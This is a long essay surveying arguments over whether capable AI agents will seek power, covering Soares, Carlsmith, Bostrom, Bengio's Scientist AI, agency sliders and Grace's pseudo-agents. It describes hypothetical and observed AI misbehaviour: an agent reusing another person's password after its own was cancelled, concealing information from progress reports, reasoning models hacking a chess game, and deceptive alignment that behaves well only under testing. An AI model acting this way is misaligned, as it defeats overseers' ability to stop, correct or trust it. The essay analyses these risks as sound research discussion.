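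On both days the agent noticed that progress had stopped, worked out why, and chose a way to restart it. It did not need to know whether a fault or a person had caused the interruption. It had no hostility to the archivist and no separate wish to survive. As Soares tells anyone who would try to shut down such a system, "you're just another wrench". A more capable agent might predict on the first day that the archivist would intervene if she saw the dates, and leave them out of its progress reports.

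The danger depends on the agent's target. If the target is a catalogue the museum is happy with, the archivist's intervention is evidence that carrying on would miss it, so the same skill leads the agent to stop. Soares replies that a system is very unlikely to end up with exactly the target its programmers intended, though he admits he offers even less argument for this claim. He points to humans, who came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Satisfying those wants led to more descendants in ancestral conditions, but people with the same wants later invented birth control.

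Long tasks may also not require much wanting. Carlsmith warns that people have often been wrong to predict that an AI system will need some ability because humans use it for the same task. In 2021, for example, it was unclear whether the language models that wrote code planned at all, though one might have expected complex code to require high-level planning. Critics of Soares's essay added that design work may involve fewer surprises than carrying out a plan. An author might be able to write a long book series with foreshadowing, one of Soares's examples of a hard long task, just by deciding on the ending first and writing it down.

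In the discussion below the essay, one participant argued that a language model already wants things in Soares's sense when it has the right prompt and runs in a loop. But a user can often replace such a model's goal by typing a new prompt, and the archivist needed an agent that drops its goal on request. Defenders of the essay accept that a system that wants only what its prompt specifies would be safe, but they say it would still count as wanting things. That is a fair defence of the essay's title, but it means that the wanting that long tasks require need not include resistance to a change of goal.

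### What training selects for

Whether a capable system resists a change of goal depends partly on its training. Some researchers think agency is a set of abilities that even an intelligent system will not develop unless training selects for them. On this view, a language model could learn to answer questions that no human can and still have no long-range plans or goals, much as the human visual system processes complex information without pursuing goals. Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find hard are often easy for machines and vice versa, suggests that scientific research might be easier to automate than desire. People find it hard to separate understanding the world from changing it, perhaps because their ancestors had to do both.

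The argument for this view is that people became intelligent by having to meet their needs in an open-ended environment, and that developers may have to train AI in a similar way. If they reward results in a complex simulated world, systems that plan ahead will get more reward, and training will strengthen whatever makes them plan ahead. Competition between systems should further favor planning ahead, although its overall effect is hard to predict, since interactions among humans also produced altruism.

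These arguments are compatible, because agency could require selection and developers could supply that selection. Early language models are consistent with both arguments. In the comments on *AGI isn't just a technology*, an essay arguing that agency is the crux of the debate, one reader objected that these models showed surprisingly little agency for their intelligence, and that alignment theorists had not predicted this. Another replied that people had connected a language model to a command line within weeks of gaining access in June 2020, because a model that acts is more useful.

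Since 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, first on problems with checkable answers and then on longer jobs with tools. *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls that AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop, predicted something similar. According to the scenario, early models behaved well because they mainly imitated people, so they were nice when told to imitate someone nice. This would not last, because companies wanted agents and would add training in coding, hacking and games, which would instil goals based on success at the task. The claim that agency needs selection may still be true, but it is much less reassuring now that developers deliberately select for persistence.

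Some evidence suggests that this training changes behaviour. When researchers asked models to beat a chess program too strong for them, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 often hacked the game without encouragement. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had less training of this kind, did so only after researchers told them normal play would not work. The reasoning models were also better problem-solvers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of ability.

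*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2025 paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, proposes that models develop persistence, dexterity and adaptability before they can perform long tasks reliably. It compares models' scores on simple tests of these traits with their scores on SWE-bench, which asks them to repair real software faults. Scores on an adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated very closely with SWE-bench scores (r = 0.95). This fits Soares's claim that finishing tasks and adapting to obstacles go together, but the results are preliminary, and almost any two abilities will correlate if newer models are better at everything. The correlation also doesn't show whether adaptable models treat people as obstacles to get around.

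In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written on AI safety, objects that training and evolution select for different things. An animal's abilities all exist because they helped its ancestors survive and reproduce, so self-preservation underlies them all. Developers choose parameters, architectures and training procedures by how well they perform tasks, and a design can succeed without any whole system surviving. This is a good reason not to expect AI systems to fear death as animals do. But the museum agent restarted the transfer without any such fear, because its task required it.

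Rewarding a system for success also does not determine which goal it learns. Bales and colleagues describe an AI system that researchers trained to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to collect shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept collecting them even where there were no monsters. Yudkowsky and Soares expect powerful systems to acquire a complicated mix of such drives, with catastrophic results. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, agrees that the concern is serious but finds it less worrying than they do.

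### Why power would serve so many goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended two theses that link strange goals to danger. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so greater intelligence alone would not make a system kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some subgoals are useful for a wide range of final goals. Bostrom's list of these subgoals, which builds on earlier work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove theorems, which could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers.

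Carlsmith applies the idea to a system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but because of a flaw in its goal, it sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. This could do serious harm but does not threaten humanity. If the system could also plan strategically, it might recognise that more computing power would help it supply town A and that engineers would try to remove its control of the grid. To avoid becoming a threat to humanity, it would have to keep ignoring these facts while using the same knowledge for everything else. Carlsmith allows that training might produce this habit, since developers will select against any power-seeking they can see, but it strikes him as "a delicate dance".

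An experiment at OpenAI produced a simple version of this behaviour. Two teams of AI players learned hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The researchers rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but did not directly reward either team for touching the objects. The hiders learned to block the entrances, the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away beforehand. Carlsmith thinks the same dynamic could apply to money or computing power in the real world. He also notes that it is unclear how much the players planned, and that nobody tried to discourage them from seizing the objects.

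Power takes effort to acquire, so a system has reason to seek it only if its goal is large enough to justify the effort. The system must also be willing to follow this reasoning to extreme outcomes. Human history is weaker evidence that agents seek power as a means to other goals than it looks. People came to dominate the planet because many individuals made slightly better tools or explored slightly further, without anyone planning it over centuries. Evolution had also given them a direct drive towards power, so it is hard to know how much they sought it for the sake of something else.

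Developers could therefore try to keep goals narrow or short-term. Carlsmith adds that a system with a short-term goal has less reason to deceive people for a later advantage. However, he expects people to want AI for long-term work such as running companies, and he thinks training on tasks with many steps may produce long-term goals. A very capable system could also do a lot of damage in a short time. Even goals learned on small tasks might grow, as human ambitions did. People evolved in fairly small groups, yet some now try to influence the whole world for centuries to come. This example doesn't show that goals usually grow, though. Training on a month-long software project, for instance, rewards finishing the project and gives the system no obvious reason to care about anything afterwards.

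Another way to limit power-seeking is to give a system rules of conduct that it follows whatever the outcome. If the museum agent had refused ever to use someone else's password, it would have stopped when the archivist cancelled its own. The reviewer of Soares's essay similarly argues that a system could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that integrity could take priority when the two conflict. Carlsmith thinks such limits might help, but he expects them to be as hard to instil as any other goal. For example, if human raters reward answers that look honest, a system may learn to appear honest without being so.

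People seem to be a counterexample to instrumental convergence, since most do not seek much power. Carlsmith answers that this reflects their circumstances as well as their ethics. It makes little sense for most people to devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A great deal of power might be that easy to get for a system much more capable than people.

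Bales and colleagues add that AI systems might pursue some of the subgoals on Bostrom's list but not others. They cite Peter Salib's argument that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling the improved version's goals. They also cite Ben Goertzel's point that safety depends on the specific goals that future AI systems develop. Those goals may be unusual, so a claim that holds for a wide variety of possible goals might not hold for them.

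Carlsmith names muddy abstractions as one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead. The argument depends on predicting that a system will seek power if it is planning towards a flawed goal, power would serve that goal, and its model of the world is accurate enough for it to work this out. This prediction is reliable almost by definition for an ideal planner, but much less so for a system that plans only loosely and in some situations. Someone could count today's coding agents as planners in the loose sense to argue that planners are coming, then rely on the ideal sense to argue that planners seek power. Katja Grace and David Thorstad take related objections much further. Carlsmith avoids relying on the idea of a utility maximiser, which others defend with theorems about rational choice.

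### What would count against the view

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Part of the view is indeed unfalsifiable. If "wanting" only means reaching a target despite obstacles, every system that reliably finishes long, difficult jobs wants things, and no observation could show otherwise. One critic of Soares's essay asked him for predictions that would distinguish his theory from others. The critic predicted that AI systems can do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without general goals that carry over from one situation to another.

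The testable claim is that skill at overcoming faults carries over to overcoming people's attempts to intervene. Researchers could test this by giving agents weeks-long jobs with faults to repair and occasional instructions to stop, in settings where ignoring an instruction would help finish the job. If agents kept getting better at repairs but still followed the instructions, even in situations unlike their training, there would be much less reason to think that problem-solving skill leads to danger. Proponents could reply that developers had trained the agents to follow instructions, so this was not their default behaviour. But if that training proved easy and reliable, it would count against Carlsmith's third premise, which says that preventing power-seeking is much harder than producing an attractive system without this protection. His second premise would be weaker if systems without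 planning and strategic awareness could do the valuable work just as well, which he says he would find a substantial comfort.

Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if a system can recognise a test. A system with a flawed goal might behave well until deployment to keep developers from changing that goal, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. Dismissing every good result on these grounds would make the view unfalsifiable. But deceptive alignment requires the ability to recognise a test and plan around it, so good behaviour by systems without that ability is real evidence about them, though it may not show how more capable systems will behave.

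## The view that AI can be highly capable without dangerous agency

Some researchers think people can get most of what they want from advanced AI without building systems that pursue goals of their own. If they are right, developers have much less reason to build the capable planners described in Carlsmith's second premise. Researchers have proposed several designs for this kind of AI without goals of its own since 2012. The designs differ mainly in which part of an agent they leave out.

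### Tools, services and divided agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI" and criticised the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for neglecting the idea. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky pointed out that a tool and an agent can make the same calculation about which action would score best on some measure. The agent then takes that action, whereas the tool shows a person the answer, its likely consequences and some alternatives.

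Tool AI makes plans but does not act on them directly, so its safety depends on how well people can judge the plans. A driver will notice if a navigation app's route crosses a lake, but a chemist who receives a synthesis with 3,000 steps may have to take it on trust, in which case her approval adds little safety.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each doing a bounded job, such as translating a book or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Unlike Karnofsky's tools, these services could act. Some would do AI research and so produce better services. Together they could outperform people at every task, including improving AI, although no single system would have a long-range or open-ended goal. A service could have such a goal, however, if somebody built it to run a company indefinitely and let it use the other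 services.

Decomposed agency keeps planning, goals and action in separate parts of a system. In the museum example, a separate planner could have suggested smaller batches without access to the server. The program that moved the records could not have looked for another password, and the goal would have been stored in a file that the archivist could edit. People could also read the messages between the parts. This protection weakens if developers train the parts together and reward them for finishing the job, because training then reinforces any message that gets a plan past the checks.

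### How Scientist AI would work

The most detailed proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call the design Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions.

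The system first needs data that separate facts from claims. Suppose a company announces that its new drug is safe. A language model trained on the announcement learns to write similar ones. Scientist AI would record that the company made the claim and when, and would treat the drug's safety as an unknown. It would then have to explain the announcement. The drug may be safe, or the company may just want to sell it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call separating facts from claims contextualisation. They would enter something as a fact only if it is a direct measurement, the result of a computation or a proven statement.

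Next, the system weighs the theories. If a theory *T* takes *L* bits to write down, its weight given the data *D* is

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−L).

The first factor measures how well the theory predicted the data. The second halves the theory's weight for every extra bit, which favours simple theories. To find the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X*, the system averages over all the theories:

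P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D).

Suppose two theories explain the drug's trial results equally well, but one takes one more bit to state. The simpler theory gets a weight of two thirds and the other one third. If the simpler theory puts the chance of a serious side effect at 1 per cent and the other puts it at 40 per cent, the system's answer is 14 per cent. Ordinary training could settle on the simpler theory alone and produce a dangerously overconfident answer of 1 per cent.

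Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network approximates the average. It learns partly from artificial examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the network's answers closer to the correct average, though they acknowledge that researchers have tried these methods only on small theories in specialised fields. In the 2026 version, the network can answer immediately or first generate intermediate statements, such as a proof sketch, and use them to improve its estimate.

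Finally, separate software decides whether to release the answer. It asks the predictor for *p₁*, the probability of some specified harm if the answer goes out, and *p₀*, the probability if it does not. It withholds the answer when

log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] > α,

where *α* is a limit that people set. If publishing a recipe for a toxin would raise the chance of a poisoning from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the difference is about 2.3 in natural logarithms, so a system with a limit of 2 would withhold the recipe. The same check could screen the actions that another AI system proposes.

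### Why its designers call it non-agentic

Bengio and colleagues base agency on three properties. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system, so a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A program that learns to sort images purely by the evidence has no such preference, but it acquires a preference if its developers give one category double weight.

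Scientist AI's designers claim that an AI system needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to it) to escape human control, so removing any one of them would avert most of the risk. Their design keeps intelligence, removes goal-directedness and restricts affordances to reporting probabilities. They restrict two properties because agency comes in degrees and either safeguard might fail.

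The claim is reasonable for a system that completely lacks one of the properties, but a useful system will rarely lack any of them completely. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that an AI confined to a single computer can still affect the world through its operators, and that a system that only answers questions influences the people who rely on its answers. Restricting affordances therefore gives limited protection against a very persuasive system, and safety depends mostly on removing its goals.

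They propose to do this mainly through consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the system for what happens after it gives an answer. A chatbot can learn to flatter if its training rewards answers that people like. A forecaster rewarded for long-run accuracy might learn to make the world more predictable. Scientist AI's training would depend only on a fixed set of data and the initial weighting of theories, so it would gain nothing by influencing people.

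A forecast can still make itself true. If a trusted system predicts a bank run, customers may rush to withdraw their money, while a calm forecast might prevent the run. Since either forecast could prove accurate, a system with a hidden goal could choose the one that serves it. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody read its answer. This keeps the system from choosing a forecast for its effect on people, although the answer then describes a slightly different world from the one in which people will use it. The imagined world must also be consistent with the data. A conditional probability is calculated by dividing by the probability of its condition, so if that is zero, every answer fits equally well and the system can again choose one to influence people.

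A theory that explains the data might contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely, because even ten extra bits of instructions would cut the theory's weight by a factor of 1,024. They also argue that planning a takeover would use computing power the network needs to make accurate predictions. Neither argument rules out the threat, so they call for more research on it.

### LawZero's safety case

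The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues states the argument about training as a theorem. It defines a dangerous predictor as one that would raise the chance of harm above a set limit even with the release check in place. To pass the check, the predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that such predictors are a tiny share of all possible ones and that training does not favor them, so it is unlikely to produce one.

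As a simplified illustration, if a disaster required twenty separate understatements, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all twenty would be 1 in 10²⁰. But a single shared flaw could produce all twenty at once, so the argument depends heavily on the paper's assumptions about how training works.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper in July, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The proof covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The paper also sets out what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. This is a serious gap, because contextualisation is supposed to stop the system from absorbing the goals of the people whose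 writing it learns from.

LawZero has also run experiments, described in its *Research*, on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances resembles a technique that developers use only during training, so a model might learn to recognise from its own internal activity that it is being trained.

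In a later CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio explains that LawZero has moved to shorter-term goals because the danger now seems closer to him. LawZero wants to show that another way of training AI can avoid reward hacking. This is less ambitious than building a complete Scientist AI, but researchers could test it much sooner.

### Limiting agency by degrees

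Developers could also build agents but limit how agentic they are. Bengio and colleagues accept that narrow agents, such as one that drives a car or runs a robot in a drug laboratory, might be safe enough if their knowledge and actions both stay within one field. They warn that several narrow systems could still collude.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring agency directly and capping it. They use three measures, which they intend to be independent of intelligence. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, whatever each one requires. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking anyone. Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail.

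They suggest an "agency slider" for each measure. Researchers would first train a probe, a simple statistical model that estimates a trait from the numbers inside a language model as it runs. A second probe would find a direction, *v*, for shifting those numbers, *h*, to strengthen or weaken the trait. The software would then replace *h* with *h* + *αv* and adjust *α* until the first probe's estimate matched the target. Other researchers have already used this method to change a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age and education. If it also works for agency, regulators could require tests before release, set lower limits for riskier uses and ban any system above a ceiling. Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency.

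Boddy and Joseph have not tested the sliders, and say they need testing. The idea also has two problems that better probes might not solve. First, their definition of goal persistence does not distinguish persisting through server crashes from persisting against people. They suggest that agents in critical infrastructure should have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, for reliability. But a power station should avoid a persistent agent that cannot tell an engineer's intervention from a fault. Second, persistence can come from outside the language model. The museum agent's restart program would have kept running however low anyone set the model's slider.

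### Planners that other people turn into agents

A system that only gives advice becomes part of an agent once a program carries out that advice. Bengio and colleagues describe how this could happen to Scientist AI. A user could write a program that queries it about what an agent with a certain goal would do next, takes that action, and includes the result in the next query. Scientist AI keeps no memory between queries, but the program supplies one. Programmers built a similar program, Auto-GPT, around OpenAI's GPT-4 in spring 2023, within weeks of the model's release.

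Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to estimate the harm from each answer and block the dangerous ones. This works only if the operator leaves the second copy in place, so the researchers say laws and treaties would have to support it.

A better reply is that advice from a system without goals is easier to check. Before running a plan, a person could ask the same predictor whether the plan would make it harder for people to intervene. Unlike an agent that wants its plan to go ahead, the predictor would have no reason to lie. The goal in the user's program is also written in ordinary code, which other people can read and change. The objection shows that agency is easy to add, but the agency people add is more visible than the kind training might produce by accident.

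A planner with no goals of its own can still produce dangerous plans. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that searching for the plans most likely to succeed resembles reward maximisation and could find loopholes in the safety rules. A very effective plan for moving the museum's catalogue might include keeping a spare password, because such plans succeed more often. To catch this, somebody would have to think to ask about it. LawZero's proof doesn't address this problem because it covers only the predictor. LawZero says it is currently researching agentic extensions.

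### Learning without acting

Chai and Railton argue that agency is central to how AI systems become more intelligent, because acting gives a system feedback. If they are right, systems that never act will fall behind in knowledge as well as in getting things done. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen made the related argument that the methods a system uses to choose actions can also help it choose what data to study, how long to think and which outside resources to use.

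The two sides draw different lessons from Go. Chai and Railton point to AlphaZero, which learned the game by playing against itself. Bengio and colleagues point out that the rules fit on one page of code, so a program can generate any number of practice games without interacting with the outside world. Both are right about Go, because a simulated game is a real game. But nobody has a comparably short set of rules for medicine, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs have generally done less well when a system has to learn how its world works.

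They propose that Scientist AI suggest the experiment it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, and that people run the experiment and add the results to the data. In the drug example, the uncertainty between the two theories is about 0.92 bits. A trial that settles the question would remove all of it, while a trial whose results both theories predict equally well would remove none. Chai and Railton themselves describe a similar arrangement, in which smart glasses guide a wearer through a repair and adapt their instructions to the results, but the wearer makes all the movements. They also list AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, among earlier achievements that people don't usually consider agents.

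So a system can learn from actions it doesn't take itself, but it learns more slowly, and how much this matters varies greatly between fields. If patients take six months to respond to a drug, it hardly matters that a person has to start the trial. A programming agent can test a change in seconds, so having to wait for a person each time would be a severe handicap.

### Commercial pressure and the agents companies built

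Gwern also argued on economic grounds that a company that uses agents will work faster and more cheaply than one that uses tools, because a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it. Even a company that prefers tools would have to switch or lose its customers. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and between countries favors more autonomous systems. They think only international coordination can stop this, and hope that a safer way to get the benefits would make coordination easier.

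Developers have moved in the direction Gwern expected. Chai and Railton cite an IBM and Morning Consult survey of 1,000 developers of business AI, which found that 99 per cent were exploring or developing agents. They write that companies already use agents in software engineering, research and office work, while robots mostly remain in research or early use. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that the best AI score on a test of real programming problems rose from 2 per cent to 71.7 per cent during 2024, and credits training that rewards models for the series of actions that solves a problem. Bengio told TIME that people don't need agents to enjoy the benefits of AI. In Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), however, he grants that most leading laboratories are still betting on agents for quick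 returns.

The 99 per cent figure makes the survey look like stronger evidence than it is. IBM sells agents, "exploring" can mean a trial that nobody relies on, and the respondents were developers rather than the firms that would use their products. The survey also doesn't show how much independence firms give their agents, such as how long an agent works before anyone checks it or which actions it can take without approval. Chai and Railton say that people still set most agents' goals, leaving the agents free only to form subgoals and carry out plans.

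Even if every firm used agents, it would not follow that companies had to build dangerous ones. Customers pay for a coding agent that finishes more work, but few would pay extra for one that carries on after they tell it to stop. Katja Grace argues that markets may even favour weaker agency. Supervision need not take much time either. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps on a job and a person needs half a minute to approve each one. Approving every step would take 100 minutes, which could cancel the savings from using the agent. If only five steps are hard to undo and the person approves just those, it would take two and a half minutes.

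Some safeguards cost much more. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio told The Guardian an AI guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A company might therefore have to pay for two frontier systems to get the work of one. LawZero has raised a little over $35 million, and Bengio hopes to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the largest scale. Competition gives a company little reason to take on this expense voluntarily, but a rule that applied to all its rivals would remove much of the disadvantage. Governments can sometimes override market incentives, and Chai and Railton report that a White House intervention temporarily blocked access to Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

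Companies could also build dangerous agents even if competition didn't require it, as with Carlsmith's flammable tables. If the training that helps an agent finish more work also makes it harder to stop, customers will get both effects. Any company that learned to separate them would have a better product, so competition would favour the safer agent, provided customers could see the difference before the less safe agents did serious damage.

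## The view that the case for dangerous agency changes its meaning midway

Some critics accept that companies will keep building AI agents but deny that this makes a catastrophe likely. They object to the reasoning that connects the two, which they reduce to a short syllogism:

1. Useful AI systems will be agents.
2. Agents seek power.
3. So useful AI systems will seek power.

The conclusion follows only if "agent" means the same thing in both premises. Shifting the meaning of a word partway through an argument is the fallacy of equivocation. For example, a feather is light, and nothing light is dark, but it doesn't follow that no feather is dark.

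The first premise is plausible if an agent is a system that carries out delegated tasks by choosing its own steps. But the second premise is doubtful for such a system, since a coding agent can fix a bug and stop. The second premise is much more plausible for a utility maximiser, which can use almost any extra resource to raise its score. If that is what "agent" means, though, the first premise is doubtful, because nobody has shown that useful systems have to be utility maximisers.

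Few people make this argument in such a simple form. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, defines agency much as Soares defines wanting, and gives the example of a chess program that reaches checkmate however its opponent plays. It claims that tools evolve towards agency because complex tasks require it, and that agency lets systems work for their own preservation. A chess program meets the definition but has no model of being switched off. The overview avoids the fallacy by adding that agency is dangerous only in combination with other capabilities, such as a system's awareness of its own situation. Carlsmith also avoids it, by making strategic awareness a separate condition. The objection applies to people who leave out such conditions or assume that agents automatically meet them.

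A charge of equivocation fails if one meaning makes both premises plausible. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a similar charge about the word "intelligence". They argue that the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control relies on general intelligence, the human kind but more of it, while Bostrom's claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal relies on instrumental intelligence, skill at reaching a given goal. They then test each meaning in both claims. AlphaGo has superhuman instrumental intelligence but models nothing beyond the board, so it is hard to see how it would escape anyone's control. A generally intelligent system could reflect on its goals, as people do, and might abandon a pointless one such as counting grains of sand. But Bostrom claims only that high intelligence can go with a strange goal, and a system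 that can reconsider its goal may also decide to keep it. General intelligence can therefore make both premises plausible. Defenders of the argument about agency likewise need one sense of "agency" that is weak enough for useful systems to have and strong enough to lead to power-seeking.

### Grace's pseudo-agents

Katja Grace argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that the meaning of "goal-directedness" changes partway through the case for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. She accepts that customers will pay for some kind of goal-directedness and that training may produce some kind by accident, but she doubts that either is the kind that makes most goals deadly.

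According to Grace, utility maximisation is that kind. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, they could settle on red cubes. But if both projects might fail for lack of energy, each person has a reason to take the energy the other is using. Grace notes some exceptions, such as a maximiser that is easily satisfied or cares only about the near future.

Grace calls a machine that pushes towards a goal without being a utility maximiser a "pseudo-agent". It tends to achieve the goal in a range of circumstances, but it won't take every opportunity to do so. Every real goal-directed system is a pseudo-agent, because perfect maximisation would take an impossible amount of computation. Grace imagines a spectrum that runs from a thermostat, through a thermostat that also controls the windows, to a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the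 house, paying for research and building a mining empire.

She calls systems less like maximisers than humans are "weak pseudo-agents". One could consist of a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough good rules, it could reliably tidy a house. But it doesn't search for ways to make the house tidier, so it won't discover strange new methods, and it may fail in a house with an unusual layout. It also has no tendency to become more coherent unless some of its rules happen to make it change itself.

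Grace argues that markets may favour a middling degree of agency. Customers want goal-directed systems so that they don't have to work out the strategy themselves. A system closer to a maximiser would work out strategies better, but if maximisers are as hard to direct as the pessimists say, it would also do more things its owner didn't want. Suppose a hospital can choose between two purchasing agents. The weaker one saves it $100,000 a year and makes mistakes that cost $5,000. The stronger one saves $130,000, but its unexpected methods do $60,000 of damage. If the hospital bears all the damage, the weaker agent is worth $95,000 to it and the stronger one only $70,000. But if half the stronger agent's damage falls on suppliers, that agent is worth $100,000 to the hospital, which will choose it even though the weaker one is still better overall. Grace accepts this problem, and expects markets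 to produce more agency than is good for society, though not necessarily a very high degree of it.

Her argument works best for harms that are frequent and visible. A hospital will notice an agent that annoys its suppliers every month, but it can't learn from experience how to avoid a disaster that happens only once. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) make this point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They agree that people probably won't build systems they know will turn out badly, but add that safety methods might work up to some level of ability and then fail suddenly, or that the harm might build up unnoticed.

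Grace also points out that the pressures towards agency have finite strength, and that causing a disaster takes a particular degree of agency. Nobody has measured either, so evidence that AI systems are becoming more agentic doesn't show that they will become agentic enough to be dangerous within any given period.

She described what the world might look like if she were right. In one version, most demand would be for systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change the world. The commercial shift towards agents since then counts against this version. In another, AI systems would make strategic plans to help Walmart make money but would rarely do anything shocking, because they would be imitating a person with that aim. That version is still possible, though the Pilates agent's cancellation of a stranger's booking suggests that even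 a system with a small goal can pursue it in an unexpected way.

### Whether weak agents could do difficult work

One reply to Grace is that a system doesn't have to be a maximiser to be dangerous. People are pseudo-agents, and they have wiped out many species and fought constantly over power. Grace herself says that people seem enough like maximisers to be alarming. This reply is correct, but it applies only to pseudo-agents roughly as coherent as people. A weak pseudo-agent might still be safe, so it matters whether weak ones could do the work people want.

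Jenner and Treutlein think such systems could do only the easier work. They drop utility maximisation from the argument and call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved. The danger then depends on how difficult the objective is. They accept that a system could drive a car across town without being dangerous. But if humanity has so far failed to achieve the objective, any system that reliably achieves it must, almost by definition, find new ways of doing so. They expect most of those ways to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.

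This is a serious problem for the house-tidying system as a model of advanced AI. Its designers can write the rules because they already know how to tidy a house, but they couldn't write rules for curing a disease that nobody understands. Gillen, in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, gives a similar reason for abandoning his earlier, less worried view. He argues that a system can deal with new obstacles only if it has some model of why its actions lead to outcomes and chooses the actions for that reason. A neural network could learn far more reflexes than anyone could write by hand, but these could also fail on problems very different from anything in training.

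Jenner and Treutlein's definition also answers the charge of equivocation, since "goal-directed" now means the same thing throughout. But their argument needs the further premise that new routes to difficult objectives usually involve taking power. Finding a new route is different from taking power. AlphaGo's strange move against Lee Sedol was a new route to winning within the game. A medical system might likewise find an unfamiliar molecule without needing control of the laboratory. Jenner and Treutlein say that some objectives, such as permanently preventing anyone from building a destructive AI, are hard enough for power-seeking to become the natural route, but they admit that this judgement rests on "fuzzy intuitions".

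The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* goes further and restates the argument without the word "agent". It locates the danger in any sequence of actions that pushes the world towards a state that is very hard to reach. The essay considers a plan picked at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with some weighting for length, knowing only that the plan would achieve a superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as a fast-running computer emulation of a human brain. It predicts that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

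If that is true, it also applies to planners with no goals of their own, since people could carry out the plan themselves. The restatement avoids the ambiguous word, but much of the argument now depends on plans being picked at random from all possible ones, and developers do not pick them that way. Their systems learn from human writing, which contains many plans that leave other people alive, and developers then train out behaviour they dislike. A commenter on the essay proposed that the right comparison is with a random choice among simple systems that perform well in training. Whether plans from those systems would be deadly depends on what training rewards, which the thought experiment doesn't cover.

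### Competition and self-modification

Even if weak agents are useful and safe, competition might push developers to build stronger ones. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Grace's essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, argues that the reward for outcompeting rivals is so large that somebody will set AI systems to improving themselves. Jenner and Treutlein add that competition makes objectives harder to achieve. A fairly weak system might place advertisements well enough to win an election, but once the other party has one too, winning means beating an opponent with the same advantage.

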